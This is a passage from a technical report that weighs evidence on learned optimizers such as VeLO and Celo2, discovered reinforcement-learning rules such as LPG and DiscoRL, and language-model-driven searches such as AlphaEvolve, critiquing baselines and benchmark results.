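In the version of AlgoPerf they used, the organisers' method sets the target for each workload at the best median result any competing optimizer has reached when 75% of the allowed time has passed. An optimizer's ratio on a workload is its time to reach the target divided by the fastest optimizer's time. Its score is the share of workloads on which this ratio stays within a limit, such as 1.1 or 1.5, averaged over a range of limits. An optimizer that is fastest on every workload scores 1. A missed target counts as an infinite time,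 so an optimizer that misses one target in four can't score above 0.75.

Rezk and colleagues' first finding concerned the claim that VeLO needs no settings. Users have to tell VeLO how many steps the run will last, and they tried both the full number that fitted in the time limit and 75% of it. With the full number, VeLO reached the training target on the molecule task but not on the advertising task. With 75%, the results were reversed. The number of steps is therefore a setting worth tuning, though standard learning-rate schedules also need it, and three of the five baselines used one.

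The second finding was about the quality of the models after a fixed number of steps:

| Workload | Training loss: best default optimizer | Training loss: VeLO | Validation loss: best default optimizer | Validation loss: VeLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo | 0.1220 (NAdamW) | 0.1229 | 0.1237 (Adam, NAdamW) | 0.1240 |
| FastMRI | 0.2692 (NAdam) | 0.2804 | 0.2850 (Adam) | 0.2851 |
| ImageNet | 0.0470 (Adam, NAdamW) | 0.1046 | 1.6345 (NAdamW) | 1.5017 |
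| OGBG | 0.0165 (Adam) | 0.0153 | 0.0462 (Nesterov) | 0.0522 |

VeLO won one training comparison and one validation comparison, on different workloads. On the molecule task, it had the lowest training loss of any optimizer but the highest validation loss, a natural concern with a method built to minimise training loss. The harm was small, since VeLO was about level with Adam and NAdamW on average precision, the task's usual measure. On ImageNet, VeLO fitted the training images less closely than Adam did but classified new ones better.

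The third finding, that VeLO was not faster, depends on which targets one looks at. These are the results by wall-clock time:

| Optimizer | Training targets reached | Training score | Validation targets reached | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 1 of 4 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 2 of 4 | 0.36 | 2 of 4 | 0.49 |
| VeLO, full step count | 1 of 4 | 0.19 | 3 of 4 | 0.71 |
| VeLO, 75% of the step count | 1 of 4 | 0.16 | 3 of 4 | 0.74 |

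VeLO did far worse than untuned Adam on the objective it was meta-trained for, but it had the best score on validation targets, close to the maximum for an optimizer that misses one target. Rezk and colleagues explain the validation result as a side effect: several of the workloads overfit, so an optimizer that fits the training data less well and takes fewer steps in the same time gets the benefit of stopping early. That is plausible, but a developer who wants a model that works well on new data would still have done better with VeLO than with Adam at its defaults.

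The same developer would have done better still by tuning. A tuned baseline in Rezk and colleagues' appendix reached 77.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 72.9% for VeLO after the same number of steps. The baseline's training loss was much higher, 0.55 against 0.10, so it did better by overfitting less. On the MRI and advertising workloads, the two performed almost identically. On the molecule task the baseline was ahead, but two of its three runs were unstable.

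Rezk and colleagues left the five main baselines untuned and chose workloads whose networks resemble those in VeLO's meta-training. Both choices favoured VeLO, which makes its failure to beat the baselines consistently more telling. But the study used only four workloads, its score can jump when an optimizer narrowly misses one target, and the default settings were the team's single guess at reasonable values. None of the four models is a Transformer, so the study doesn't test VeLO on language models. Metz and colleagues' own run with an 8-billion-weight model is the stronger evidence against VeLO there.

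*PyLO* (2025), which brings learned optimizers to the PyTorch library, later reported more favorable results for VeLO. It compared VeLO with Adam on three sizes of vision Transformer over 150,000 steps of ImageNet training. VeLO stayed stable at all three sizes and was competitive with Adam. µLO, a learned optimizer that needs less compute and was meta-trained on shorter runs, diverged early on the small and large models.

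### Cheaper optimizers that generalise better

After VeLO, researchers mostly stopped scaling up. *Celo* (2025) describes an optimizer that needed only 24 GPU-hours of meta-training. VeLO's own design, retrained with the same 24 GPU-hours, did slightly better with a 512-unit LSTM than with a smaller one, but clearly worse than Celo. *Celo* concludes that better designs can help far more than bigger ones.

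Celo2 went further, with 4.5 GPU-hours on a single Nvidia L40S chip. VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months come to about 2.9 million chip-hours, more than half a million times as many, though the chips differ. Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained Celo2 on four image datasets shrunk to 8×8 pixels, with runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. Its per-weight network is as simple as VeLO's, with eight units in each layer instead of four, and there is no LSTM. Several other choices account for the difference in how well it generalises:

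- *Celo2 leaves the learning rate to the user.* It only learns the pattern of the update, so it doesn't have to guess a good schedule for a model unlike any in its meta-training. VeLO's main selling point, that nobody has to tune it, is gone.
- *It rescales every update to a standard size.* In a test on a language model with 30 million weights, this lowered the validation loss from 3.96 to 3.81.
- *It borrows from hand-designed optimizers.* Celo2 passes the update for each weight matrix through the same matrix operation that Muon uses, and it hands embeddings and biases to Adam.
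- *Its meta-training varies the problems.* Randomly rescaling the weights of the small networks made the biggest difference of any single choice. It lowered the loss from 4.42 to 3.81, which is a fall in perplexity from 83 to 45.

Making the per-weight network larger than eight units per layer did not help. The loss was 4.13 with four units, 3.81 with eight, and slightly above 3.81 with 16 or 32.

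Moudgil and colleagues then trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, by their count about a million times larger than the networks used to meta-train Celo2. Celo2 stayed stable and finished ahead of both AdamW and VeLO. On ImageNet, it reached VeLO's final validation loss in about half as many steps. On Atari games, it did about as well as AdamW, while VeLO got stuck at low scores.

AdamW may not have performed at its best in the language tests. The Celo2 team searched widely over its learning rate, guided by settings from earlier work, but ran it with $\beta_2=0.999$. They describe 0.95 as the standard choice in recent language-model work and use it in Celo2's own average of squared gradients, where switching from 0.999 to 0.95 lowered the loss by 0.08. AdamW might have improved by a similar amount.

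The comparison with Muon, on a model with 124 million weights, is more telling because Moudgil and colleagues set up one version of Celo2 to differ from Muon only in starting from the output of its learned network instead of a plain running average of the gradients. Both then apply the same matrix operation and rescaling, and both use Adam for the remaining weights. The final losses were 3.3564 for Muon and 3.3559 for Celo2, a difference of 0.0005. Wen and colleagues ignored any difference smaller than 0.003 when tuning other optimizers. In this comparison, the learned network performed about as well as a running average.

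Huang and colleagues identified another weakness, which is that such optimizers learn mostly from the early stages of training. Every run used to train the optimizer starts from random weights, and if run lengths vary evenly on a logarithmic scale between 100 and 2,000 steps, half of the runs end before about step 450, whereas real runs last tens of thousands of steps.

Their method, called ELO, saves the state of a model at the point where its loss was lowest and restarts from there 80% of the time. On its own this makes meta-training collapse, because a poor optimizer meets difficult late stages before it can handle easy early ones. So the optimizer begins by imitating an existing one. Its meta-training loss is

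$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{imitate}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{task}}$$

where $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. At first the optimizer only has to copy the expert's updates, mostly their direction and to a lesser extent their size, and by the end only the loss of the model it is training counts. AdamW was the better teacher for a simple per-weight network. Muon was better for Celo2, which already contains Muon's matrix operation.

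Meta-training took less than seven hours on one H100 chip. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.81 | 74.03 |
| Simple per-weight network | 65.31 | 32.10 |
| The same, meta-trained with ELO | 74.08 | 75.15 |
| Celo2 | 75.76 | 75.86 |
| Celo2, meta-trained with ELO | 76.11 | 76.42 |

ELO took the simple network from useless to roughly as good as AdamW without changing its design. The best optimizer in the table beat AdamW by 0.3 points on the ResNet and 2.4 on the ViT. Huang and colleagues tuned the amount of image distortion separately for each optimizer. This was fair, and it was necessary because the learned optimizers overfitted at the setting that suited AdamW, as one would expect from methods that learn by lowering the training loss.

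Celo2 with ELO had a lower validation loss than AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon had the lowest loss on a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on about 10 billion tokens of text. The order may have changed because Huang and colleagues used the two smaller models, but not the largest, to choose how to train the learned optimizer. They chose Muon as the teacher based on results from the 30-million-weight model, and the 80% restart rate based on results from the 124-million-weight model.

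### Which kind of gain?

Like Lion, learned optimizers fail the output test, so they count as new learning rules, at least for the optimizer. They don't change the loss the model minimises or the order in which it sees the data.

VeLO saves steps on small tasks and spares developers the repeated runs that tuning takes. Trying 15 learning rates for Adam takes 15 training runs, or 15 short trials, while VeLO needs one run. Celo2 loses this tuning advantage, and Moudgil and colleagues put its runtime per step at 1.3 times Adam's, although this varies by task. At that ratio, it must use at least 23% fewer steps to match Adam's total training time. It also stores about four running averages per weight, twice as many as Adam, which is a problem on chips that are short of memory.

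No result so far passes the catch-up test as a capability gain. VeLOdrome's speedups measure how much longer Adam needs to reach VeLO's loss, which assumes that Adam does reach it. On one VeLOdrome task, a small network trained with dropout (randomly switching off units), VeLO succeeded and almost every other optimizer failed outright. But NAdamW, with its 1,000 trials, also succeeded on that task.

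In Huang and colleagues' ImageNet runs, which lasted about 80 passes over the photographs, Celo2 with ELO reached 76.4%. In Google's older experiments with Lion, AdamW trained the same ViT-B/16 design for 300 passes and reached 80.1%. The two teams used different set-ups, and Celo2 would presumably also improve with 300 passes. But AdamW can clearly reach 76.4% with more training, so the gain in the table is in training efficiency.

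Learned optimizers have done worst at scaling to larger models, and the two proposed explanations, too little meta-training and the design of the optimizer, suggest different fixes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers generalize to larger models less well than strong hand-designed ones. They blame their meta-training, which used only four tiny tasks because they lacked the compute for more, and believe that larger-scale meta-training is crucial. VeLO had that compute and thousands of times as many tasks, but it still fell behind at around 500 million weights. Celo2 scaled past that size with 4.5 GPU-hours of meta-training, mainly by borrowing more of its design from Adam and Muon.

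## Have machine-discovered rules improved reinforcement learning?

Machine-discovered rules have probably improved reinforcement learning on games. Google DeepMind's DiscoRL is a neural network that sets learning targets for game-playing agents. DeepMind reports that it matches or beats the best human-designed rules on several sets of games. Outsiders have tested it only on a small scale, with mixed results. In one test, it beat DQN, a standard method from 2015, on two of six games. In the other, it mostly did worse than a human-designed rule for teams of agents. In both tests, the agents had far less practice than in DeepMind's own experiments.

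### What the rule has to decide

Lion and VeLO change how a network's weights are updated, but not the loss those updates are meant to reduce. A loss is easy to define for a language model learning from text, because the next piece of text is the right answer. In reinforcement learning, an agent isn't given right answers. It acts in an environment such as a game, receives rewards, and has to work out which of its actions led to them, which is hard when a chess player who is beaten on move 60 may have made the mistake on move 20.

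Most human-designed rules handle this by having the agent predict its future reward. DQN trains a network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the reward the agent will collect from now on if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. It then moves that estimate towards

$$\text{target}=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward the agent just received, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose a goal worth 1 point is three moves away and $\gamma=0.9$. The estimate for the last move settles at 1, the one before it at 0.9 and the first at 0.81. Researchers call this bootstrapping, because the agent learns from its own later estimates.

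People chose future reward as the quantity to predict and wrote the formula for the target. A discovered rule can replace both, which changes the objective but can leave the optimizer the same. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) trained agents with DiscoRL, using the discovered rule to set the targets and ordinary Adam to update the weights.

### Learned Policy Gradient, the 2020 forerunner

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) introduced Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), which it describes as the first method to discover an entire update rule, including what to predict. An agent trained with LPG outputs its policy $\pi$, which gives the probability of each action, and a vector $y$ of 30 numbers with no assigned meaning.

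LPG itself is an LSTM that reads a stretch of 20 steps backwards, from the last to the first. At each step it reads the reward, whether the episode ended, $\gamma$, the probability the agent had given to the action it took, and the vector $y$ before and after that action. It never sees the screen or which action the agent chose, so the same rule works in any game. It returns a number $\hat\pi$ and a target vector $\hat y$, and the agent's weights $\theta$ change in proportion to the average of

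$$\hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)-\alpha_y\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}\big(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y\big)$$

The first term makes the action more likely if $\hat\pi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The second pulls $y$ towards $\hat y$, where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are and $\alpha_y$ sets the strength of the pull. A2C, a common human-designed rule, has a similar first term but replaces $\hat\pi$ with the difference between the reward the agent got and the reward it expected.

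The vector $y$ has no direct effect on behaviour. It becomes useful only if LPG learns both to give it a meaning and to use that meaning when setting $\hat\pi$, which makes the search hard. But $y$ can carry information about distant rewards. Many training episodes were much longer than the 20 steps used for each update, so a reward 500 steps away could affect the current update only through the agent's predictions.

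To train LPG, the team ran many agents at once in 15 toy environments, mostly small grid worlds where the agent collects objects. After several updates to an agent, they measured its reward and worked backwards through those updates to find how LPG's own weights should change (the meta-gradient). VeLO's meta-training avoided meta-gradients because they are unstable over thousands of steps. The LPG team kept them manageable by working back through only a few updates at a time.

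LPG beat A2C on most of the 15 environments. Another version learned only $\hat\pi$ and received a standard, human-designed prediction of future reward. It did much worse than LPG and was not clearly better than A2C, so most of LPG's gain came from discovering what to predict. However, LPG had largely rediscovered the idea of predicting future reward. The values of $y$ were large near rewards and spread to neighbouring squares, and a simple network could recover the true future reward from $y$ almost as accurately as a standard method could estimate that reward.

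LPG also worked on Atari games, which are far more complex than the environments it was meta-trained on. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* reports better-than-human scores on 14 of the games. LPG still performed worse than A2C overall, though it beat A2C on a few games.

### How DiscoRL learns a rule

DiscoRL follows the same plan with a much larger search and real games. According to the project page *disco rl* by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), whose full paper appeared in Nature, the search works as follows:

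1. The rule starts as a neural network, the meta-network, with random weights. At first it gives agents random instructions.
2. Hundreds of agents play in parallel, each in its own environment.
3. The meta-network reads each agent's actions, rewards and predictions. It returns the action probabilities and predictions the agent should have had, and the agent moves towards them.
4. The system estimates how well the updated agents perform and works back through their updates to find the change to the meta-network that would have made them perform better.
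5. The meta-network changes accordingly, and the process repeats. New agents replace the old ones when their time is up.

After discovery, the rule's weights stay fixed, and new agents can learn from it in other games.

The rule this search found goes beyond expected reward. According to the project page, its predictions also capture what will happen fairly soon, such as an unusually large reward or how undecided the agent will be about what to do.

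Gaspard, citing the Nature paper, reports that the search used 2,048 of Google's TPU v3 cores for 60 hours. That is about 123,000 core-hours, or 61,000 chip-hours at two cores per chip, roughly 2% of what VeLO's meta-training used. The version trained on Atari performed best after about 600 million steps on each of 57 games, or 34 billion steps in total. Each agent in the published Atari tests played for 200 million steps, so the search used as much game experience as 171 such agents. If the rule halved the experience an agent needs, it would take about 340 training runs to save as much experience as the search used.

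### The rules from 57 and 103 games

The team produced two rules. It discovered Disco57 using the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark. For Disco103, it added ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds.

| Rule | Environments used for discovery | Tests on unseen environments |
|---|---|---|
| LPG | 15 toy environments | Atari |
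| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
| Disco103 | The same 57 games, ProcGen and DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

Crafter is a survival game, NetHack is a dungeon game that is notoriously hard for AI, and Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes. Results on the unseen games matter most because the Disco57 rule was shaped by Atari games. Agents trained with it on Atari start from scratch, but a high score there is still partly a score on the training set.

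DiscoRL beat the state of the art or was competitive with it on a number of these benchmarks, according to Oh, Kemaev and colleagues. They also say that performance rose with the number, variety and difficulty of the games in the search, which is the reason for preferring Disco103. The project page doesn't give scores or margins, so readers can't tell from it how large the gains are. The team has released Disco103's weights and code, and both of the outside tests below used them.

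### DiscoRL against DQN on small budgets

Gaspard mainly asked whether randomly generated games, which are unlimited in supply, could replace human-designed ones in the search. His games are random neural networks. The state is a list of 32 numbers, the agent picks one of four actions, and one random network computes the next state. Half of the reward depends on whether the agent follows a hidden random strategy, and the other half is another network's score for the new state. He kept 16 games in which a variant of DQN could learn to do better than a fixed pattern of moves.

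Discovering the resulting rule, GREMLIN, took 616 GPU-hours and 225 million steps of experience, about 150 times fewer steps than Disco57. He then trained new agents with GREMLIN, the same network before any meta-training, Disco103 or DQN. The table gives the agents' average scores on six human-designed games after 4 million steps, with five agents per method.

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
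|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN beat its untrained version on all six games, so training on random games helped on these games too, but DQN still beat it on every one. GREMLIN came closer to DQN on the random games, with at least 88% of DQN's gain over random play in each group of games. Gaspard acknowledges that a single search can't show whether a longer one would let GREMLIN match DQN.

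The last two columns matter most for DiscoRL. Disco103 beat DQN on Qbert and Seaquest but lost to it on the other four games. Its lead on Seaquest is smaller than the spread between agents trained with the same method, and its Qbert scores also varied a lot. This is a weak result for a rule that supposedly rivals the state of the art, because DQN is far from the best human-designed method.

But the test was also hard for Disco103. The search that found it used agents that learned from screen images over 20 to 200 million steps. Gaspard's agents had small networks that read a list of numbers, and they trained for only 4 million steps. VeLO also had trouble with runs unlike those in its meta-training.

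### Playing with a partner

DiscoRL's search used single agents. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested how an agent trained with Disco103 performs when it has to cooperate with a partner that is also learning. They compared it mainly with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams of agents. PPO is a widely used rule that limits how far each update can change an agent's behaviour.

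On three simple tasks with moving particles, Disco103 averaged a lower score than MAPPO in all 24 pairs of runs. In a task where two robots shelter each other from the wind, it scored 0.31 over the course of training, against MAPPO's 0.46. In a navigation task, it was far behind after 131,000 steps but slightly ahead on reward after a million, 1.83 to 1.74, though the lead fell just short of the usual threshold in one of the paper's two significance tests. MAPPO's teams still finished the task in 95% of attempts, compared with 68% for Disco103's.

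Luo and Li's most favourable result for Disco103 comes from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. They paired each trained agent first with its training partner and then with ten unfamiliar ones. In the table, the values before training are the final values minus the reported changes.

| Overcooked | Disco103 | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Score with its own partner | 2.8 | 18.5 |
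| Score with unfamiliar partners, before training | 13.3 | 12.8 |
| Score with unfamiliar partners, after training | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| Time in collisions with unfamiliar partners, before training | About 10% | About 10% |
| Time in collisions with unfamiliar partners, after training | 13% | 28% |

The paper emphasises that Disco103 scored more than three times as much as MAPPO with unfamiliar partners, and takes this as a sign of flexibility. But both agents got worse at working with strangers, and an untrained agent did better than either. Some of the unfamiliar partners were competent programs that can cook soup largely on their own, and an agent that has learned very little mostly stays out of their way. Disco103 had learned very little with its own partner, so staying out of the way explains its higher score at least as well as flexibility does.

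Luo and Li also tried to improve Disco103 by continuing its meta-training on cooperative tasks. In Overcooked, the best adapted rule raised an agent's score with unfamiliar partners by 0.21 points, compared with 0.38 for the original rule. Both figures have wide margins of error and come from shorter runs than those in the table. They report that in team play the agent's discovered predictions become almost uniform and carry little information. However, they give an entropy of 8.485 for the 600-way prediction, while the maximum for a single choice among 600 options is $\ln 600\approx6.4$ nats, so that measurement needs explaining before anyone relies on it.

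Their training runs were even shorter than Gaspard's, at most about a million steps, so neither paper contradicts the Nature results, which concern longer runs with one agent. But both show that Disco103 isn't a drop-in replacement for human-designed rules across reinforcement learning.

### Other ways to search for a rule

A meta-gradient is only one way to find such rules. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods, using four rules that replace different parts of training. The rules were LPG; LPO, which replaces the part of PPO that penalises large changes in behaviour; a simple learned optimizer; and OPEN, a learned optimizer that takes about 20 features of the training run as input.

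The basic method was to train a neural network as the rule, with evolution strategies or, for LPG, a meta-gradient. The alternatives copied the trained rule into another network, turned it into a formula, or had a language model (OpenAI's o3-mini) propose rules as code. No method won everywhere:

- *Copying into a network of the same size* sometimes made the rule work better in new environments, at no cost in extra game experience. For LPG, the improvement was within the margin of error.
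- *Turning the network into a formula* worked for LPO but failed for rules with many inputs.
- *Language-model proposals* needed only tens of candidates where evolution needs thousands, and they generalised best for LPO and the simple optimizer. They failed on the version of OPEN without memory. On the version with memory, the best proposal was very close to Adam, the program the search had started from.

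The comparison left LPG out of the language-model trials because there was no known algorithm to start from. Rules like DiscoRL, which invent their own predictions, also have no obvious human-written predecessor. Training a network as the rule may therefore be the only one of these methods that works from scratch for them, which is a point in its favour despite the computation it needs.

Goldie and colleagues trained each rule only once, as is usual in this compute-heavy field, so a lucky or unlucky run could change the ranking. The main results divide every score by the trained network's score, which ranks the search methods but gives little evidence of whether any of the rules beats a well-tuned human one. The study did not include DiscoRL.

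### Less experience or a higher score?

DiscoRL clearly fails the output test, since it gives agents different targets from any earlier rule. On the savings test, it could reduce the amount of experience agents need. Researchers call a rule sample-efficient if it reaches a given score in fewer environment steps, which this report counts as a training-efficiency gain. The saving in computing time may be smaller, because Goldie and colleagues rate neural-network rules as slower to run than formulas.

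The standard test in reinforcement learning compares scores after a fixed number of steps, so it can't show whether a rule only learns faster or can also reach scores that other rules can't. The DiscoRL project page doesn't describe any test of whether tuned human-designed rules catch up with more training.

Discovered rules may produce real capability gains in reinforcement learning more often than discovered optimizers do, because a game-playing agent collects its own data, while a language model sees the same text whatever optimizer trains it. An agent that never finds a reward has nothing to learn from, and more steps of the same behaviour may not help. In Gaspard's Acrobot test, one of the five GREMLIN agents had not learned to reach the goal after 4 million steps.

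The outside tests provide weak evidence for the same conclusion. Disco103 tended to start slowly and do better later. Its Qbert score rose from 327 after 500,000 steps to 874 after 4 million, and in Luo and Li's navigation task it went from well behind MAPPO to slightly ahead when the run was eight times longer. A sample-efficient rule would show the opposite pattern. But these are two noisy cases, and neither shows that the human-designed rule had stopped improving.

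DiscoRL looks strongest on scaling. According to Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, it still works for agents with many more weights and much more experience than those used in the search, whereas VeLO fell behind on large models. No outside group has checked this. Both 2026 papers used smaller agents and shorter runs than the search did.

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, for example by rewarding correct answers. The DiscoRL project page lists only games among its tests, and the later studies used games, simulated robots and similar small tasks. None of this work involved training a language model, so it doesn't show whether a discovered rule would help there. The setting is quite different, because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step, while Gaspard's human-designed games offer between 3 and 18 actions. An AI company could have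 tried such a rule without publishing the result.

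## Have language-model agents found new training methods?

Language models have written new activation functions and reinforcement learning rules, some of which beat the standard ones on small tests. Companies that use AlphaEvolve report large gains in training speed and model quality, but most have published no method. No developer of a large released model seems to have documented an agent-discovered change to its learning rule. Agents have done much better at making existing training code run faster.

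### What AlphaEvolve's users report

In their progress report of May 2026, Novikov and colleagues list gains in several neural networks besides Klarna's and Schrödinger's:

| Network | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| DeepConsensus, a Google model that corrects errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants |
| A Google network that plans power flows in electricity grids | Finds a workable plan in over 88% of cases, up from 14% |
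| Google's Earth AI models | 5% more accurate at predicting the risk of natural disasters |
| Models that the advertising company WPP uses on campaign data | 10% more accurate than its own manual optimisation |

Google and its customers measured all of these results themselves. Novikov and colleagues don't explain what AlphaEvolve changed, how large the tests were or how well tuned the older versions were. The jump from 14% to 88% on power grids is so large that the first network was probably far from its best design.

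Klarna's result is the most interesting for this question because model quality improved as training speed doubled. Faster code alone wouldn't change the trained model, so either AlphaEvolve changed the network or its training, or Klarna used some of the saved time for more training. Taken at face value, this would be a training-efficiency gain on a model that a company uses. But Klarna hasn't published the model's size, the quality measure or the baseline.

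Schrödinger's fourfold speedup came from faster computation, not a new way of learning. According to Sanu and Nawalgaria (2026), in *How Schrödinger sped up molecular discovery by 4x with Alphaevolve*, the bottleneck was Ewald summation, a way of adding up long-range forces between particles. AlphaEvolve replaced the slow loops that computed this sum with matrix multiplications that a chip can do in parallel, and every candidate had to pass accuracy tests. The speed score rose from 7.9 to nearly 30. Running the finished model also became four times faster, which a new learning rule could not have achieved, because models use learning rules only during training.

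### Activation functions from a small laboratory

Novikov and colleagues also mention "neural network building blocks" among AlphaEvolve's successes, without details. They probably mean *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions* (Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues, 2026), since two members of that team appear in the progress report's acknowledgements. An activation function is the function that each layer applies to its numbers after the matrix multiplication. Without it, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication. The classic choice is ReLU, which is $\max(0,x)$, and a popular smoother version is GELU, which is $x$ times the probability that a standard normal random number is below $x$.

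AlphaEvolve started from ReLU and could write any Python function that stayed within a limit on arithmetic. The search scored each candidate as follows:

1. Build small networks that use the candidate function.
2. Train them to reproduce known formulas, such as polynomials, waves and equations from physics, on inputs from one range, for example 0 to 0.5.
3. Test them on inputs from another range, for example 0.5 to 1.
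4. Use the error on the second range as the score.

The team tested outside the training range because it wanted functions that help a network generalise, and most activation functions already fit the training data about equally well. AlphaEvolve first rediscovered known functions, including GELU. It then began adding waves to them. The new function that did best overall on standard tests was

$$\text{GELU-Sinc}(x)=\text{GELU}(x)\left(1+\frac{\sin(\pi x)}{2\pi x}\right)$$

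The bracket is close to 1.5 for inputs near zero, exactly 1 at $x=1$, and approaches 1 for large inputs, so the function is GELU with a ripple around zero. Vitvitskyi and colleagues suggest that the ripple helps a network extend repeating patterns beyond the range of its training data.

They then trained established networks with these functions from scratch on four standard datasets. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are image collections, molhiv is used to predict which molecules inhibit HIV, and CLRS-30 tests whether a network that learned classic algorithms on small inputs can handle larger ones. The laboratory column gives the error on the synthetic data, where lower is better. The other columns give scores out of 100.

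| Function | Laboratory error (× 0.001) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | CLRS-30 | molhiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 93.1 | 94.7 | 73.5 | 86.2 | 75.6 |
| GELU | 78.8 | 94.8 | 74.5 | 87.4 | 75.8 |
| GELUSine | 54.7 | 94.6 | 74.5 | 86.7 | 76.5 |
| GELU-Sinc | 68.7 | 94.8 | 73.9 | 88.7 | 77.6 |
| Turbulent | 29.8 | 88.6 | 61.0 | 83.3 | 75.5 |

GELU-Sinc beat GELU by 1.3 points on CLRS-30 and 1.8 on molhiv, but lost by 0.6 on ImageNet. These differences are small, and the table has no margins of error. The Turbulent function had by far the lowest error on the synthetic data but lost to ReLU on all four real datasets, by 12.5 points on ImageNet. It adjusts to the average and spread of the numbers in a batch, and those statistics were peculiar to the synthetic data. Later in the search, AlphaEvolve wrote more elaborate functions of this type, which scored better on the synthetic data and worse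 on images.

GELU-Sinc is a real discovery by a language model, but it is an activation function, not a new learning rule. It changes the network and leaves the loss, the method of computing gradients and the optimizer unchanged.

### Learning rules tested on short runs

Some recent searches have targeted the learning rule itself. Marfinetz (2025), in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers*, published in December 2025, used an old-fashioned genetic algorithm and no language model, but his test conditions show how small such a search can be. Each candidate optimizer combined up to four of seven standard ingredients, such as the gradient, its sign and Adam's update. The winner moves each weight by

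$$\Delta w=-\eta\left(0.73\,\text{sign}(g)+3.63\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon}\right)$$

where $m$ and $v$ are Adam's two running averages. On CIFAR-10 it scored 0.697 against Adam's 0.647. The score is test accuracy plus a bonus of at most 0.05 for low training loss.

Each candidate trained three small image networks for 500 steps, about four passes over 15,000 images. The final comparison used 1,000 steps on the same three datasets. Marfinetz describes no tuning of Adam, and he did not test Lion. The factor of 3.63 raises the learning rate of the winner's Adam part from 0.0012 to about 0.0044, compared with Adam's usual 0.001. The winner also uses a warm-up and a falling learning rate. Adam with the same rate and schedule might have closed much of the gap, but nobody has reported that test.

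In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, 2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the candidate algorithms by rewriting and combining programs over ten generations. Their instructions ruled out standard reinforcement learning mechanisms, including bootstrapping. The agent's network and its optimizer (Adam) stayed fixed, so the models could change only the objective. Each candidate trained 25 agents, five in each of five simple environments, and one generation took about 30 hours on four A100 chips.

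GPT-5.2's candidates scored far better than Claude's, and the team kept the best rule from each of its two searches. Both rules learn a model that predicts what the environment will do next, and use it to plan a few steps ahead. CG-FPD trains the agent to copy the plans, while DF-CWP-CP adjusts the agent by working backwards through the predicted steps. The table compares them with the best of four human-designed rules: PPO, A2C, DQN and SAC, a standard rule for continuous movements.

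| Environment | Used in the search? | Best human-designed rule | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Yes | 500 (three tied) | 500 | 500 |
| LunarLander | Yes | 250 (DQN) | 241 | 261 |
| MountainCar | Yes | −128 (PPO) | −106 | −109 |
| Acrobot | Yes | −62 (DQN) | −91 | −79 |
| HalfCheetah | Yes | 4,989 (SAC) | 2,408 | 2,104 |
| Reacher | No | −2.05 (SAC) | −2.67 | −5.43 |
| Swimmer | No | 95 (PPO) | 248 | 220 |
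| Inverted Pendulum | No | 1,000 (three tied) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Walker2d | No | 4,595 (SAC) | 1,604 | 1,298 |
| Pusher | No | −25.5 (PPO and SAC) | −27.2 | −39.9 |

An evolved rule came first in three environments, tied in two and lost in five. The clearest win was in Swimmer, an environment not used in the search, where both evolved rules more than doubled PPO's score. SAC scored at least twice as high as either rule on the two running robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

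Sygkounas and colleagues made two choices that favoured the evolved rules. They tuned those rules' settings in each environment but describe no such tuning for the human-designed rules. They also scored each run by its best performance, although the evolved rules often got worse before the end of training. The team says its rules recombine existing mechanisms and aren't fundamentally new. That is a fair description, since planning with a learned model is an established approach in reinforcement learning.

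### Agents on hidden datasets

Few of these comparisons test a method on data that the search didn't use. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoGen, a system designed to make such tests routine. It is unrelated to DiscoRL. Each DiscoGen task specifies a field, such as image classification, and the parts of the training program that an agent may rewrite, such as the loss, the optimizer or the network. The agent can run experiments on some datasets, and DiscoGen then uses the agent's code to train networks on datasets the agent never saw.

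The number of tasks is huge because the choices multiply. Language modelling has three editable parts, four datasets and two types of program. There are $2^3-1=7$ ways to choose which parts can be edited and 50 ways to split the datasets if some can go unused. With two starting points and three goals (quality, speed or energy), that gives $7\times50\times2\times2\times3=4{,}200$ tasks. All 14 fields together have about 100 billion tasks.

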